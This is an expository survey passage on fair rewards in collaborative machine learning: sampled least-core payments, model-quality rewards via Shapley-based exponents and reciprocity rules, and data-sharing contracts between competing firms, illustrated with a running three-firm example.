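Like the Shapley value, the core test needs a value for every coalition, which takes too much computation for large pools. Yan and Procaccia instead solve the linear programme for a random sample of coalitions. They prove that, with high probability, the result respects the least-core limit for all but a small fraction of coalitions. The sample needs to grow only in proportion to the number of players. They also prove that the number of coalitions needed for the nucleolus can grow exponentially.

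A small fraction may still be too many, since one group with a good reason to leave can break up a pool. In an example adapted from *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026), ten of twenty firms can together produce the entire value, and the other ten add nothing. If an evaluator wrongly believes that the other ten could also produce the entire value without the first ten, it assigns the wrong value to fewer than one coalition in a thousand. Yet the smallest possible shortfall appears to rise from zero to half the total.

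Sampling is also worse at exposing harmful members than at finding useful ones. When Kera and colleagues used only 10% of the coalitions in games with 10 or 14 players, least-core methods still scored about 0.98 out of 1 at identifying useful players. But the two methods that had scored 1 at identifying distractors with all coalitions fell to between 0.86 and 0.88. Pools of that size should evaluate every coalition if they can. Once the values are known, the smoothed method takes seconds even with 16 players, while an exact nucleolus takes more than half an hour.

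Other methods reduce different parts of the computation. Wang and colleagues found that their method of predicting coalition values also improves estimates of the least core. Gemp and colleagues avoid the linear programme by starting from an equal division and repeatedly shifting payment to underpaid coalitions from the other participants. In voting games with 100 players, this usually gave a smaller shortfall than sampling in the same computing time. Ni and colleagues build coalitions one member at a time and stop when a new member adds little or the coalition nearly matches the full pool. In a test with 16 participants, this reduced the number of models from 65,534 to 97, but it could miss a firm whose data are useful only when combined with several others'.

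Harris and colleagues add coalitions only as needed. They solve the programme for a few coalitions, search for one that the resulting division underpays, add its inequality and solve again. They want to pay the creators of web pages that an AI system uses to answer a question. A group of pages is worth 1 if the system can answer correctly from those pages alone, and 0 otherwise. In tests with 32 documents per question, the shortfall was no larger than with random sampling, and the method made 3 to 17 times fewer calls to a language model. A faster version used a language model to guess which groups were underpaid, but it gave no credit to up to 47% of the documents that held the full answer.

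No creators have yet received payments under the proposal, and its results show that stable payments would be hard to achieve. Even the good divisions left some groups short by roughly half the total value or more. If two creators' pages each contain the whole answer, each creator could claim the full payment, and the least core can at best give them half each.

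## Giving firms models of different quality instead of money

Payments don't work if the weak firms have no money, and Sim and colleagues (2020) add that a government sponsoring a pool may not be allowed to pay firms out of tax revenue. They therefore give every firm a model instead of money, with better models for firms that contributed more.

Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models*, describe their system as the first to give each member of a federated pool its own version of the model, matched to its contribution. Members rate one another's contributions, so they don't need a central server. Sim and colleagues soon added the game theory, including how much the models can differ in quality before a member leaves.

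The pool could give every firm a copy of its best model, so a firm gets a worse one only if the pool has made it worse on purpose.

### What the rewards have to satisfy

Sim and colleagues measure a model by information gain. In the earlier example of that measure, A and B alone have models worth 0.203 each, C has one worth 0.626, and the full pool can build one worth v(N) = 0.752. Write r<sub>i</sub> for the value of the model firm i receives. The main conditions are:

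- Feasibility: no firm gets a model worth more than v(N).
- Weak efficiency: at least one firm gets the full model.
- Individual rationality: no firm gets a model worth less than its own.
- Fairness: useless data earn a worthless model, and equally useful firms get equally good models. A firm that is more useful to some group, and never less useful to any, gets a better model. A firm that improves its data while the others stand still gets a better model than before, unless it already has the best one.
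- Stability: no group could leave and build a model better than the one each of its members has now.
- Group welfare: the models' total value is as high as possible.

Stability is easier to achieve when firms receive models than in the core, where they receive money and a group leaves if its members could get more in total. Firms that leave to build their own model would each get a copy of it, so they would all gain only if it were better than the model each of them already has.

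The fairness conditions rule out rewarding each firm according to its own data alone, or according to what the pool would lose if the firm left. Under the second scheme, A would get 0.059, the little it adds to B and C together, and no credit for how useful it is to B when C is absent. The Shapley value includes both contributions.

Group welfare conflicts with fairness because total value is highest when every firm gets the full model, including a firm with no data.

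### One exponent

Sim and colleagues settle the conflict with a formula that has one adjustable number, ρ:

$$r_i = \left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_{\max}}\right)^{\rho} v(N)$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is firm i's Shapley value and φ<sub>max</sub> is the largest in the pool. The firm with the largest value always gets the full model. At ρ = 1, the others get models whose quality is proportional to their Shapley values. Lowering ρ narrows the gaps, and at ρ = 0 everyone gets the full model.

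The Shapley values in the example are 0.122 each for A and B and 0.507 for C, a ratio of 0.241. At ρ = 1, A would receive a model worth 0.241 × 0.752 = 0.181, less than the 0.203 its own model is worth. Strict proportionality would therefore leave both weak firms worse off than if they had not joined.

For everyone to do at least as well as alone, ρ must be no higher than

$$\rho_r = \min_i \frac{\ln\big(v(\{i\})/v(N)\big)}{\ln\big(\phi_i/\phi_{\max}\big)}$$

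where the minimum is over the firms that don't already get the full model. For A and B this is 0.92. The limit for stability replaces v({i}) with the value of the group made up of i and all firms whose Shapley values are no higher than i's:

$$\rho_s = \min_i \frac{\ln\big(v(C_i)/v(N)\big)}{\ln\big(\phi_i/\phi_{\max}\big)}$$

For A, the group C<sub>i</sub> consists of A and B, who could build a model worth 0.347 without C. They stay if ρ is at most 0.54.

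Checking one condition per firm is enough to rule out any group leaving, however many groups there are. The formula guarantees each firm a model at least as good as any it could build with all the firms whose Shapley values are no higher than its own. In any group, the member with the highest Shapley value would be leaving only with such firms, so it has no reason to go, and the group can't form without it.

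| ρ | Value of A's model | As good as | Expected error of A's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 4.4 observations | 0.70 |
| 0.92 | 0.203 | 5 observations | 0.67 |
| 0.54 | 0.347 | 10 observations | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.527 | 19 observations | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.652 | 27 observations | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.752 | 35 observations | 0.22 |

The table leaves out C because C gets the full model at every value of ρ, gaining 0.126 over working alone. With model rewards, the pool can only give A and B weaker models. It can't turn part of A's improvement into income for C, as it could with payments.

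The two limits are ceilings, and a pool can operate below them. Sim and colleagues suggest a smaller ρ if the firms want a larger total benefit, or if they don't yet know who will contribute most. When they don't know, a low ρ protects each firm in case it turns out to be the weak one.

### Making a model worse by the right amount

Once the formula has set the value of A's model, someone has to build a model with exactly that value. Sim and colleagues add random noise to the other firms' outcomes and adjust its variance until the model has that value. One could instead train the model on part of the pooled data, but the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of records, and perhaps none of them gives the right value.

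In the example, A's model uses A's own 5 observations unchanged and the other 30 with added noise. The observations already have a noise variance of 10. To bring A's model down to 0.347, the server has to add noise with a variance of 50 to each outside observation, which makes its total noise variance six times as large. At ρ = 0.10, adding noise with a variance of 3.7 is enough.

Leaving A's own data clean has two advantages. A can't improve the model by retraining it on data A already has, and noise can't push the model's value below 0.203, because A's own observations always count in full. The server therefore can't build the model worth 0.181 that ρ = 1 requires.

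Noise makes the result depend partly on chance, because two draws of the same size give different models. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) compares adding noise with likelihood tempering, which trains on the pooled data but counts each record as a fraction of a record. On a synthetic dataset, tempering moved the model more evenly between one trained on none of the pooled data and one trained on all of it at full weight. In the three-firm example, counting each of the 35 observations as two sevenths of an observation would give A a model worth 0.347.

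With a model this simple, however, A could undo the tempering if it knew the fraction used. Tempering pulls A's estimate halfway back towards the starting guess, so A could double its distance from that guess and recover the pool's average. A can't remove random noise that way. But if the server draws separate noise for A and B, they can compare their models and cancel part of it. Together they could build a model as good as one fitted to 16 observations, when each was supposed to have one only as good as 10 would give.

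### How well the models predicted

Sim and colleagues first tested the scheme on artificial data, with three simulated firms holding 250 records each. The first firm's records covered the whole range of one input, and the other two firms' records covered half the range each. The second and third firms were therefore especially useful to each other, much like A and B. Their Shapley values were 29.2 and 30.8, close enough to the first firm's 34.6 for every firm to gain even at ρ = 1. Only stability required a lower ρ, at which the third firm's model was as good as the one it could have built with the second firm alone. Predictions improved as ρ fell.

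They then divided records of 442 real diabetes patients and 1,600 real records of Californian houses among simulated firms. They sorted part of each dataset by one characteristic, such as age, before cutting it into blocks of random size, so that firms held different amounts of partly overlapping data. They scored each model by the probability it assigned to the true outcomes, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

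As mentioned earlier, a firm's model predicted worse after pooling about 15% of the time in these tests. On the diabetes data at ρ = 0.5, the model a firm received as its reward predicted better than its own in 631 of at most 750 cases. When Sim and colleagues repeated the test with an unsuitable type of model, that number fell to 388.

More data make a model more certain, so if it is still wrong, it gets a worse score. Sim and colleagues found that this happened more often when the type of model was unsuitable or when the firms' starting assumptions were already good. They warn that it can also happen to firms with plenty of their own data. C is therefore most at risk, since it has little to gain from better predictions anyway.

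Some weaker firms even received models that predicted better than the strongest firm's. In a test with ten simulated firms, most of the models at ρ = 0.5 predicted about as well as the full one, because the pool had more data than it needed. A model with less information is therefore not always less accurate. The pool should compare A's and C's models on real cases before telling A that its model is worth half of C's.

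### Equal gains for every pair

Sim and colleagues leave ρ to the firms. Filter and colleagues remove the choice by requiring balanced reciprocity, under which any two members gain equally from each other's presence. If r<sub>i</sub>(S) is the value of firm i's model when coalition S pools, then

$$r_i(S) - r_i(S \setminus \{j\}) = r_j(S) - r_j(S \setminus \{i\})$$

for every pair i and j in S. If A gained much more from C than C gained from A, C could threaten to leave and demand concessions. In games with money, the economist Roger Myerson showed in 1980 that the same condition leads to the Shapley value. With models that the pool can copy, it leads to a different rule.

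The rule works upwards from small coalitions. A and B are equals, so as a pair they both get the full 0.347. If A and C pool, C gets the full 0.693, a gain of 0.067 over working alone. A may gain only the same amount, so its model is worth 0.269. When all three pool, C gets 0.752, which is 0.059 more than it would have with B alone. A must therefore also get 0.059 more than it would have with B alone, so A and B each get 0.405, as good as 12.5 observations. They have no reason to leave as a pair, because without C they could build only a model worth 0.347.

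This is the only rule that meets four conditions: feasibility, weak efficiency, balanced reciprocity, and the requirement that firms outside a coalition keep what they have alone. Once the models for all smaller coalitions are set, balanced reciprocity fixes the difference in value between any two members' models, so the values can only rise or fall by the same amount. Feasibility and weak efficiency then fix them all by requiring the best model to be worth exactly v(S).

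Filter and colleagues state the result without requiring feasibility, but their proof relies on it. Without feasibility, A could get the full model when it pools with C, and C would then be owed a model worth 1.117, which the pair can't build. Individual rationality and slightly weakened versions of Sim and colleagues' fairness conditions follow if feasibility is required and adding a firm never lowers a coalition's value.

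The exponent formula gives A and B the same 0.405 at ρ = 0.43. But if only A and C pooled, the same exponent would give A a model worth 0.374 instead of 0.269. Filter and colleagues prove that the formula violates balanced reciprocity using three players whose separate values of 1, 2 and 3 add up when they pool. At ρ = 1 the formula gives them 2, 4 and 6, while balanced reciprocity gives 3, 5 and 6.

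Equal gains are less fair than they sound, because a clinic would get a worse model for joining a better hospital. A's gain is limited by how much it can improve C's model. If C had 250 observations instead of 25, A could add almost nothing to C's model, so it could take almost nothing from C. A's model would then have a value of 0.356, as good as a model trained on about 10 observations, even though the pool would hold 260.

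A newcomer can also lower an existing member's reward. In another of Filter and colleagues' examples, a player gets a reward of 7 in a group of three but only 5 when a fourth joins, because the newcomer can largely replace that player. The player would then have good reason to keep the newcomer out.

### Counting gains as ratios

Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, keep the exponent formula but change the measure of contribution. Instead of the amount a firm adds to each group, the ratio-based version averages the percentage by which the firm raises the group's value:

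$$\frac{v(S \cup \{i\})}{v(S)} - 1$$

A firm gets no credit for joining an empty pool, where the ratio is undefined.

The paper's motivating example compares a firm that raises accuracy from 10% to 20% with one that raises it from 90% to 92%. The paper wrongly states that the ordinary Shapley value rewards the second firm more, although the first firm's gain is larger, at 10 percentage points against 2. A fairer comparison would be 10% to 20% against 80% to 90%. The ordinary Shapley value treats these gains as equal, while dividing each gain by the starting accuracy gives the first eight times as much credit.

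The change hurts A and B, although Filter and colleagues expect it to help smaller contributors. Adding C to A more than triples the value of A's model, while adding A to C raises the value of C's by only 11%. A also loses the credit for being first, which made up more than half of its ordinary Shapley value. A's contribution falls from 24% of C's to 14%, and at ρ = 1 A's model would be worth 0.103. ρ would have to be at most 0.66 to keep A and B from losing by joining, and at most 0.39 to keep them from leaving as a pair.

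The paper reports a simulation with seven participants in which the weaker ones do better under the new ratio-based value than under the ordinary one. But by the paper's formulas, at ρ = 1 the weakest participant would get about 0.7 under the ratio-based value and about 1.2 under the ordinary one, compared with 1 on its own.

The paper's more useful result is that both measures satisfy slightly weakened versions of the incentive and fairness conditions, so those conditions don't determine a single rule. For A, B and C, switching measures has the same effect as raising ρ. In a pool with firms of several different sizes, switching could raise one weak firm's reward while lowering another's, which changing ρ can't do.

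### Should anyone get a worse model than the pool can build?

At the highest ρ that keeps the pool together, A's expected error is 0.50. Giving A the full model would lower its error to 0.22 and cost almost nothing. Withholding the full model doesn't directly benefit anyone, since C's model is the same either way. If A is a clinic, the larger error harms its patients.

*Fairness in Federated Learning*, a review of 121 papers, makes this objection. It argues that a poor model in medicine or finance may harm patients or customers rather than the institution that contributed too little. Low contributors may also face barriers they can't remove, such as a lack of staff or equipment, and a contribution score can penalise a firm whose data differ from everyone else's because it serves unusual customers. Only one of the 26 papers the review found on rewarding contributions ran experiments on data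 relevant to its stated application, so most of the evidence can't show how a degraded model would affect the people who depend on it.

Proportional fairness also assumes that firms choose how much they contribute, as *Models of fairness in federated learning* (2021) states. If A has few records because it serves a small town, giving it a worse model can't encourage it to find more patients.

The argument for unequal models is stronger if A can collect more data. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) gives the example of clinical trials, where data are slow and expensive to collect and equal rewards would be unfair to the researchers who spent the most. In the three-firm example, a sixth observation would improve A's model by 0.032 if A worked alone. In a pool where everyone gets the full model, the same observation improves A's model by only 0.011, so A has much less reason to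 collect it. At ρ = 0.54, the improvement is 0.039, which is more than A would get by working alone.

A much smaller penalty works nearly as well. At ρ = 0.25 the sixth observation is worth 0.031 to A, about the same as when A works alone, and A's model is as good as one trained on 19 observations instead of 10. Even ρ = 0.10 nearly doubles the incentive compared with full sharing, and a firm that contributes nothing still gets nothing. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* measures fairness by the correlation between contributions and rewards. Every ρ above zero is perfectly fair to A, B and C by this measure, because A and B are identical, so it gives no reason to prefer a harsh penalty to a mild one.

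The incentive works only on the weak firms. C gets the full model at every ρ, so a 26th observation is worth 0.011 to it whether or not the pool degrades the others' models. If C worked alone, the observation would be worth 0.014. Giving A and B worse models therefore can't strengthen C's incentive, though paying C for its data could. The incentives also depend on honest reports, and Sim and colleagues (2026) note that they can't prove firms do best by reporting honestly when the pool divides rewards by the largest Shapley value.

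There is a good argument for unequal models if C would otherwise refuse to join, because a model worth 0.405 is still much better for A's patients than the 0.347 that A and B could manage together. But in this example C gains 0.126 from an equal pool, and making the others' models worse adds nothing to that gain. C might still refuse because joining is expensive or because it thinks equal rewards are unfair. Contributing to C's costs would address the first concern without making anyone's predictions worse.

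A pool whose members don't compete should therefore start with ρ at zero, which gives every contributor the full model, and raise it in small steps only if firms stop collecting data. Hospitals could also agree on a minimum accuracy for every member's model, however little that member contributes. The choice is harder for banks that pool data to judge the creditworthiness of small businesses, an example from Lyu and colleagues. A large bank may hold back its best data because smaller banks could use the shared model to take its customers. Such a bank benefits if the others receive a worse model.

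## When the firms compete for the same customers

In the pools described so far, C's gain or loss depended only on its own model. If the three firms sell to the same customers, C can improve its model and still earn less because A's and B's models have improved more.

### Customers go where the predictions are better

Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, study firms such as hotel booking sites, which don't set the hotels' prices and compete mainly on how well their recommendations fit. A new customer first picks a site and then accepts or rejects what it offers. A firm's precision, P(N), is the probability that a customer who visits will accept the offer, when the firm's model has N observations. The firms' past customers all come from the same population, so firms with equal amounts of data have equal precision.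 Firm i's market share is

$$m_i = \frac{P(N_i)^r}{\sum_j P(N_j)^r + P_\varnothing}$$

where r measures how strongly customers respond to differences in precision and P<sub>∅</sub> is the attraction of firms outside the arrangement. Profit is the probability of making a sale, m<sub>i</sub> · P(N<sub>i</sub>). Precision therefore counts twice, since it brings in visitors and then turns them into buyers.

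Suppose that P(n) = n/(n + 10), r is 1 and there are no outside firms. A and B then each satisfy 33% of their visitors, and C satisfies 71%. Out of 1,000 customers, C attracts 517 and sells to 369, while A and B each attract 241 and sell to 80. If all three pool everything, each satisfies 78% of its visitors, attracts a third of the market and sells to 259. A's and B's sales rise by 222%, while C's fall by 30% even though its model has improved.

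C would lose less if the pool also took customers from other firms. With these formulas, C gains from full pooling once firms outside the pool hold more than about 73% of the market.

### What a firm can expect if it stays out

In the earlier games, a coalition's value depended only on its members. Here it also depends on what the other firms do. C sells to 369 customers if all three firms work alone, but to only 298, or 19% fewer, if A and B pool without it. So before C refuses an offer, it has to guess what the other two will do next.

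One cautious way to handle this is the α-core, in which a coalition leaves only if all its members would gain however the remaining firms regroup. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, adapt it to competing firms and prove that there is always at least one grouping that no coalition would leave. They also show that this standard is too lenient. With one very large firm, one medium firm and one small firm, it accepts a pool of the two larger firms, although the largest would earn more if all three worked alone. The largest stays only because the other two might pool if it left, even though the medium firm doesn't want to pool with the small one. C has more reason to fear that A and B would pool, since doing so would raise each firm's sales from 80 to 146.

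### A contract that keeps market shares constant

Colin-Mourre and colleagues let each firm share any portion of its data with each of the others. They prove that a contract is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no firm can gain without another losing, exactly when at least one firm ends up with all the firms' data. If no firm has all the data, each can receive enough extra data to raise every firm's precision by the same percentage. No firm then loses market share, and all sell more. Once one firm has all the data, its model can't improve, and it loses customers if its rivals get more data.

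The equal-gain contract raises all precisions by the same percentage until the largest firm, j, holds all the data:

$$P(N_i) = P(n_i)\cdot\frac{P(n_{\text{total}})}{P(n_j)}$$

In the example, C receives all 10 outside observations, which raises its precision by 8.9%. A and B each need only 0.7 observations for the same percentage rise, from 33.3% to 36.3%. (Fractions make sense here because an observation can stand for a large batch of records.) Market shares don't change, and all three firms sell 8.9% more.

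| Arrangement | Data of A and B each | Data of C | Sales of A and B each | Sales of C | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 5 | 25 | 80 | 369 | 530 |
| Equal-gain contract | 5.7 | 35 | 88 | 402 | 578 |
| A and B get as much as C can give without losing | 7.5 | 35 | 113 | 369 | 595 |
| A and B pool without C | 10 | 25 | 146 | 298 | 589 |
| All three pool everything | 35 | 35 | 259 | 259 | 778 |

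The contract captures only 19% of the possible gain, 47 additional sales out of 247, but it is easy to agree on because its formula contains neither r nor P<sub>∅</sub>. Firms that disagree about how customers choose between them would still calculate the same amounts of data. They only have to agree on how precision grows with data.

A firm might try to report less data than it has, so that it can use the hidden data in its own model and keep it from its rivals. Suppose C hides 10 of its 25 observations. It still receives 10 from A and B, so it ends up with 35. But on the reported figures C has gone from 15 observations to 25, a much larger improvement than going from 25 to 35, and the contract gives A and B 1.6 observations each to match it. C's sales drop from 402 to 385. If A hides one of its five observations, it gets back 0.47 instead of 0.70, and its sales drop from 88 to 84.

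Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that the contract is strategyproof against under-reporting, meaning no firm can gain by it, whatever the others report. The proof assumes that each additional observation improves precision by less than the one before, and that firms can't exaggerate because they must give a trusted party a copy of everything they declare. Rounding to whole records could let a firm gain slightly, by at most 0.06% if the smallest firm has 100 records, precision is n/(n + 1) and r is 1.

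### A test on hotel bookings

Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on public booking records from the travel site Expedia, which groups similar hotels into 100 clusters. They trained random forests, models that combine many decision trees, to predict which cluster a customer would book. A prediction counted as a success if the booked cluster was among the model's top one, three or five. They then divided 20,000 bookings among two to ten simulated firms, each with 90%, 75% or 60% as much data as the next larger one.

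Every firm's profit rose, by between 8% and 68%. The smallest gain came with two unequal firms and the easiest task, and the largest with several nearly equal firms and the hardest task. Because the contract keeps market shares constant and the simulation had no outside firms, these percentages equal the improvement in the largest firm's accuracy. On a hard task, accuracy keeps rising until all the data are used. When the firms are nearly equal, the largest starts with less data and benefits more from the others' data. Gains also grew with the number of firms, but only because the total was fixed at 20,000 bookings, so each firm started with fewer.

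The measured accuracy curves did not quite meet the proof's condition, so Colin-Mourre and colleagues searched for cases where under-reporting would be profitable. A single dishonest firm could gain at most 0.038% of its profit. When two firms misreported at once, one of them could gain up to 1.416%.

These results show how accuracy grows with data, but not whether customers actually switch sites, because the market-share formula determines that. The largest simulated firm never held more than 62.5% of the data, while C holds 71% in the example, so the test doesn't cover a market that unequal.

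### Equal percentages and the strong firm's lead

Colin-Mourre and colleagues defend equal percentages by pointing out that a firm with a lot of data may refuse to join if its rivals double their sales while its own rise by 10%. That is a good argument for why C would sign, but it doesn't settle whether A and B should find the terms fair. They hand over all their data and get back 0.7 observations each, and 33 of the 47 additional sales go to C. C could let them have 113 sales each instead of 88 without losing anything itself.

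The contract is also designed to protect C's lead, and the gap in precision widens from 38 percentage points to 41. If each sale produces a new record, C collects far more new data than A or B, and its lead may keep growing. Colin-Mourre and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied how the contract affects the firms' ability to win future customers.

The more immediate problem is that A and B do better by pooling without C. They would then sell to 146 customers each, compared with 88 under the contract, which measures gains against a market where nobody pools. If gains are measured against the two-firm pool instead, the same rule gives A and B about 12 observations each, and they sell to 159 customers each while C sells to 324. C sold to more than that before anyone pooled, but it would sell to only 298 if A and B pooled without it. The firms therefore have to agree on the starting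 point as well as the rule, and the choice of starting point matters more to A and B than the 8.9%.

### Competing on quantity or price

Tsoy and Konstantinov consider firms whose models lower their costs, such as taxi companies that use predictions to schedule drivers. With n observations, the cost of one unit of service is

$$c(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^\beta}$$

where a is the cost with a perfect model and β is higher for easier learning tasks. A second parameter, γ, measures how similar the firms' products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. If two firms compete by choosing how much to supply, which economists call Cournot competition, firm i gains from full sharing with firm j when

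$$(2-\gamma)\left[\frac{1}{n_i^{\beta}} - \frac{1}{(n_i+n_j)^{\beta}}\right] > \gamma\left[\frac{1}{n_j^{\beta}} - \frac{1}{n_i^{\beta}}\right]$$

The left side reflects the firm's own savings, and the right side reflects the cost advantage it gives up. If the firms compete by setting prices instead (Bertrand competition), the factor 2 − γ becomes 2 − γ − γ². The left side is then smaller whenever the products are at all similar, so sharing is harder to justify.

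For C and B, with β = 1, the inequality holds for C only if γ is below 0.08, which means their products would have to be almost unrelated. On a harder task, with β = 0.5, the limit rises to 0.13. When products are nearly identical and β = 1, C would share only with a partner that has at least 41% of the combined data under quantity competition, or at least 50% under price competition, and B has 17%.

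Firms can reach more agreements when they can share only part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that two firms bargain by maximising the product of their gains, and find that the smaller firm shares all its data while a much larger one shares almost none in return. At γ = 0.8, C would give B about 1% of its data, a quarter of an observation, in exchange for all five of B's observations. Under the equal-gain contract, C would give B 0.38 observations. The two models describe quite different markets but produce similar terms, and B gets little under either.

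Tsoy and Konstantinov also analyse an open treaty, in which any firm may join and all members share everything. A firm always wants to join a pool that holds more data than it does, so the members are always the smallest firms, up to some size. In the example, A and B join, which makes C more willing to join too. Under the paper's profit formula with β = 1, C prefers full pooling to everyone working alone only if γ is below 0.07. Once A and B have pooled, the limit rises to 0.17, because C has already lost much of its advantage. In simulations with three and four firms under quantity competition, coalitions were smaller on average when products were more alike and when the learning task was easier.

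### When a giant is in the market

Weaker firms have more reason to pool if they face a much stronger outsider. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2020) illustrate this in *Coopetition Against an Amazon* with two small retailers. Each retailer knows a different fact about every customer, and they need both facts to be sure which of two products the customer wants.

Suppose that out of 100 customers, both retailers guess right for 56, only the first for 12, only the second for 27, and neither for 5. The giant guesses right for all 100. These figures are invented but fit the paper's assumptions. Customers who get the right offer from more than one seller choose between them at random.

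| | Sales of first retailer | Sales of second retailer |
|---|---|---|
| No giant, no sharing | 40 | 55 |
| No giant, full sharing | 50 | 50 |
| No giant, sharing only for the 5 hard cases | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Giant present, no sharing | 24.7 | 32.2 |
| Giant present, full sharing | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Without the giant, the second retailer refuses full sharing because it would lose 5 sales. A mediator can still help both retailers by collecting their data and sharing only the data on customers whom neither could serve alone. With the giant, both retailers gain from full sharing. Of the two retailers, only the second guesses right for 27 customers, and the giant takes half of them. If the first retailer makes them the right offer too, the giant takes only a third. The second retailer loses some of these customers to the first, but gains some of the 12 that only the first had guessed right.

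If the second retailer's exclusive group were much larger than the first's, that exchange would no longer compensate the second retailer. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz show that in this case, the best scheme is for the first retailer to share everything and the second only part. They also prove that if the small firms' combined data reveal exactly what each customer wants, sharing that is profitable without the giant remains profitable when the giant is present. If the data leave some doubt, a giant can make sharing unprofitable.

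### Sharing models or live predictions

C might be willing to share what it has learned from past customers but not its predictions about new ones, or the reverse. *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference* (Gafni, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2024) compares these two options with sharing everything and sharing nothing, and finds that each of the four can be the best contract both firms would accept.

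A stronger lender can earn less by sharing with a weaker competitor. Suppose half of all applicants are good risks, a good loan earns €1,000 and a bad one loses €1,000. The stronger lender judges 80% of applicants correctly and the weaker one 70%. When both offer a loan, the applicant picks one at random. By the paper's formulas, the stronger lender earns €175,000 per 1,000 applicants without sharing and the weaker one €75,000. If they share everything, each earns €150,000, because both follow the stronger lender's prediction whenever the two differ. The stronger lender therefore refuses to share, since it would no longer predict better than its competitor and would earn €25,000 less.

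Sharing everything becomes attractive when mistakes are expensive. If a bad loan costs two and a half times what a good one earns, and the lenders are right 90% and 85% of the time with independent errors, they earn the most by lending only when both predictions are favourable. Sharing then raises the stronger lender's profit by 27% and the weaker lender's by more.

Sharing only predictions on past cases can also help by showing how often the two lenders make the same mistakes. If their predictions nearly always agree, the weaker lender may learn that it would lose money by competing and stop lending. It avoids those losses, and the stronger lender no longer has to split its good loans. Sharing only live information is seldom best, but Gafni and colleagues construct a case where it is. One firm knows which gene mutation causes a disease and who carries it, and another knows from spending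 records who has been exposed to the environmental trigger. If they exchange facts about each person but not the research, the first firm can predict every case correctly while keeping its scientific lead, and the second is no worse off.

Gafni and colleagues also ran a simulation on real loans from the lending site LendingClub. They gave one lender a random quarter of the information about each loan and the other a tenth. Depending on the cost of a bad loan, the best acceptable contract was to share everything, only past predictions, or nothing. Sharing both kinds of prediction worked about as well as training a joint model on all the data. Competitors may therefore be able to get most of the benefit without exchanging raw data, though the test covered only two simulated lenders.

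### Paying a rival for its help

Money can compensate a firm for the customers it loses. *Cooperate to Compete* proposes that rivals pay each other according to how closely they compete and how much their models differ. Firm i receives from firm j

$$p_{ij} = \xi\,\gamma_{ij}\,(\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i)$$

where ε is a firm's training error, γ<sub>ij</sub> now measures the rivalry between the two firms, and ξ is the rate of compensation. What one firm receives, the other pays, so the scheme needs no outside money. The rate may not exceed what any rival earns per unit of the difference in error, since a firm that had to pay more than that would do better to leave. The payments therefore cover only part of the harm from competition.

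In the paper's simulations, ten organisations trained a shared image classifier and decided how much artificial data to generate for it. They generated less when rivalry was stronger. At moderate rivalry, payments recovered about 28% to 35% of the total benefit lost to competition. Raising the rate from 10 to 200 increased the amount of artificial data by 107% and 91% on the two easier tasks and by 33% on the hardest. The revenue and rivalry figures are assumptions, so the percentages are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size.

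Payments achieve more among A, B and C if nothing limits the rate. Suppose each sale is worth the same to every firm and the three pool everything, which sells to 778 customers. A and B must keep the value of at least 292 sales between them, or they will pool without C. C and either weak firm must keep at least 614 between them, because they could get that much by pooling and competing against the third firm. If A and B pay equal amounts, C keeps between 450 and 486. Each weak firm then pays C the value of 95 to 113 of its 259 sales and keeps between 146 and 164. If competition law allows such payments, all three firms would do much better than under the equal-gain contract.

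### What customers gain or lose

The results also affect customers, who aren't players in any of these games. In the booking example, 778 customers out of 1,000 find a suitable hotel under full pooling. Under the equal-gain contract, which protects C's market share, only 578 do, so 200 customers go without a booking they could have had.

This comparison assumes that each customer visits only one site. If customers instead compare offers from all three sites, and the sites' mistakes are independent before pooling, 87% of customers find something suitable without pooling and only 78% do after full pooling. Full pooling gives the sites the same model, so a customer who gets a bad offer from one site will get an equally bad offer from the other two.

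*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) shows that better predictions can leave customers worse off even when firms don't pool. Suppose three firms see a group of customers they can't tell apart, of whom 60% want one product and 40% want another. Two firms offer the popular product and win 30% of the group each, and the third offers the other product and wins 40%. Every customer finds what they want. Now suppose better data let the firms sort customers more accurately, so that in a group that looks alike only 30% want the less popular product. The third firm then gains by switching to the popular product, because it wins a third of the group instead of 30%. All three firms now offer the same product, and 30% of the customers don't get the one they want.

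With m firms, the change comes when the minority falls below 1/m of the group. Further improvement eventually helps again, as the minority shrinks towards zero. Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals in simulations with image data, where better inputs sometimes lowered the accuracy that users got from competing firms.

*Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing* (2022) finds that full sharing among online sellers makes customers better off but lowers the sellers' profits, while sellers that can choose what to share may raise their profits at the customers' expense. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that when two firms compete on quantity and their costs are already close, sharing raises the combined welfare of firms and customers.

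*Selling Data to a Competitor* (2023) shows that one firm can profitably sell data to another without harming any customer. The buyer keeps its ordinary price, and the seller withholds data about customers who would have to pay more if the buyer knew about them. The firms earn more than they would without a sale, but less than they would from the most profitable one. A regulator could require this restriction without banning the pool.

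Customers who buy predictions directly can also combine several suppliers' models. Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu (2025), in *Markets for Models*, let a customer buy any number of models and average them. Each firm can then charge only what its model adds to the others. If N firms use the same method on separate data, and V is the variance of each firm's prediction, each charges

$$\frac{V}{N(N-1)}$$

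With an entry cost of 0.25 and V = 0.5, two firms enter and charge 0.25 each. If V falls to 0.4 because the method improves, a second firm could charge only 0.2, which is less than the entry cost, so it stays out. The remaining firm then charges the customer everything its model is worth to them, leaving them no better off than without it. Customers gain most when the models are just noisy enough for a second firm to enter.

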